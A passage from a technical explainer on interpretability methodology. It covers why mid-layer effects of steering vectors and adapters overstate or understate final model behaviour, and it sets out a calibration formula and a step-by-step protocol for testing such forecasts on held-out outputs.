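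The objection is that people who use or deploy a model care about its final behaviour. In the earlier example of sudden cancellation, an effect of −3.0 shrinks to −0.3 by the output, so using the first figure to predict the final effect would overestimate it tenfold. If later layers successfully compensate for an intervention meant to remove a dangerous ability, the removal has failed, however large the effect was halfway through the model.

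No standard correction factor would solve this, because repair varies from token to token and layer-wise effects sometimes underestimate the final effect. Nadaf's vectors changed the answer even though the lens showed almost no effect, and an adapter's small disturbances may add up over a long solution. Predictions of behaviour from layer-wise effects are best treated as hypotheses to test on the model's output.

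### Testing the proxy on held-out outputs

A researcher who wants to use a layer-wise effect as a forecast can calibrate it first. Let E be the effect at a chosen layer and T the total effect on the outcome. On a calibration set of interventions, fit

forecast of T = β · E, with β = (sum of E·T) / (sum of E²).

Suppose layer-wise effects of −1, −2 and −4 in the calibration set correspond to total effects of −0.3, −0.6 and −1.2. The correlation is perfect, and the slope β is 0.3. For an intervention with a layer-wise effect of −6, the forecast total effect is −1.8. If a backup component starts to compensate at that strength and the true total effect is −0.5, the forecast is 3.6 times the true effect, so the test has to cover the strengths that the researcher plans to use.

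A sound test would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose the outcome, the layer and the measure before looking at the test results. Leave out the last few layers, where agreement with the next-token score is almost automatic.
2. Run the same intervention with random vectors of equal size and with vectors meant for other tasks. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), copying the target activations through all later layers counts as an effect of 1. On this scale, a Llama model's steering vector scored 0.82, while a vector for another task scored −0.03. In the study's other model, the intended vector scored 0.54 and the one for another task 0.67, so the effect was not specific to the intended task.
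3. Compare the forecast with simpler ones, such as the average total effect in the calibration set or the size of the edit. A proxy that can't beat these adds nothing.
4. Test on prompts, wordings and interventions that played no part in choosing the layer, strength or β. Report the size of the errors and how often the forecast has the wrong sign, as well as the correlation.
5. Look at individual prompts. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, steering can help on average and still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some samples.
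6. Let the model finish its answers, and report how many reach the length limit in each condition. Score the final attempt separately from the first, so that recoveries are visible. Success on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee the same response in free text.
7. Try several strengths, and measure unrelated abilities as well as the damage checks described earlier. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a comparison in which stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions, so a score at one strength can hide the cost.

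To choose a layer, the researcher should also intervene at a range of layers on a small set of prompts and score the finished answers. They should then use new prompts to compare the layer picked by the proxy with the best layer from this sweep, a random layer and a fixed default. For the adapters that Labiosa and colleagues trained, using the deepest window would have been the least harmful choice in all three usable models.
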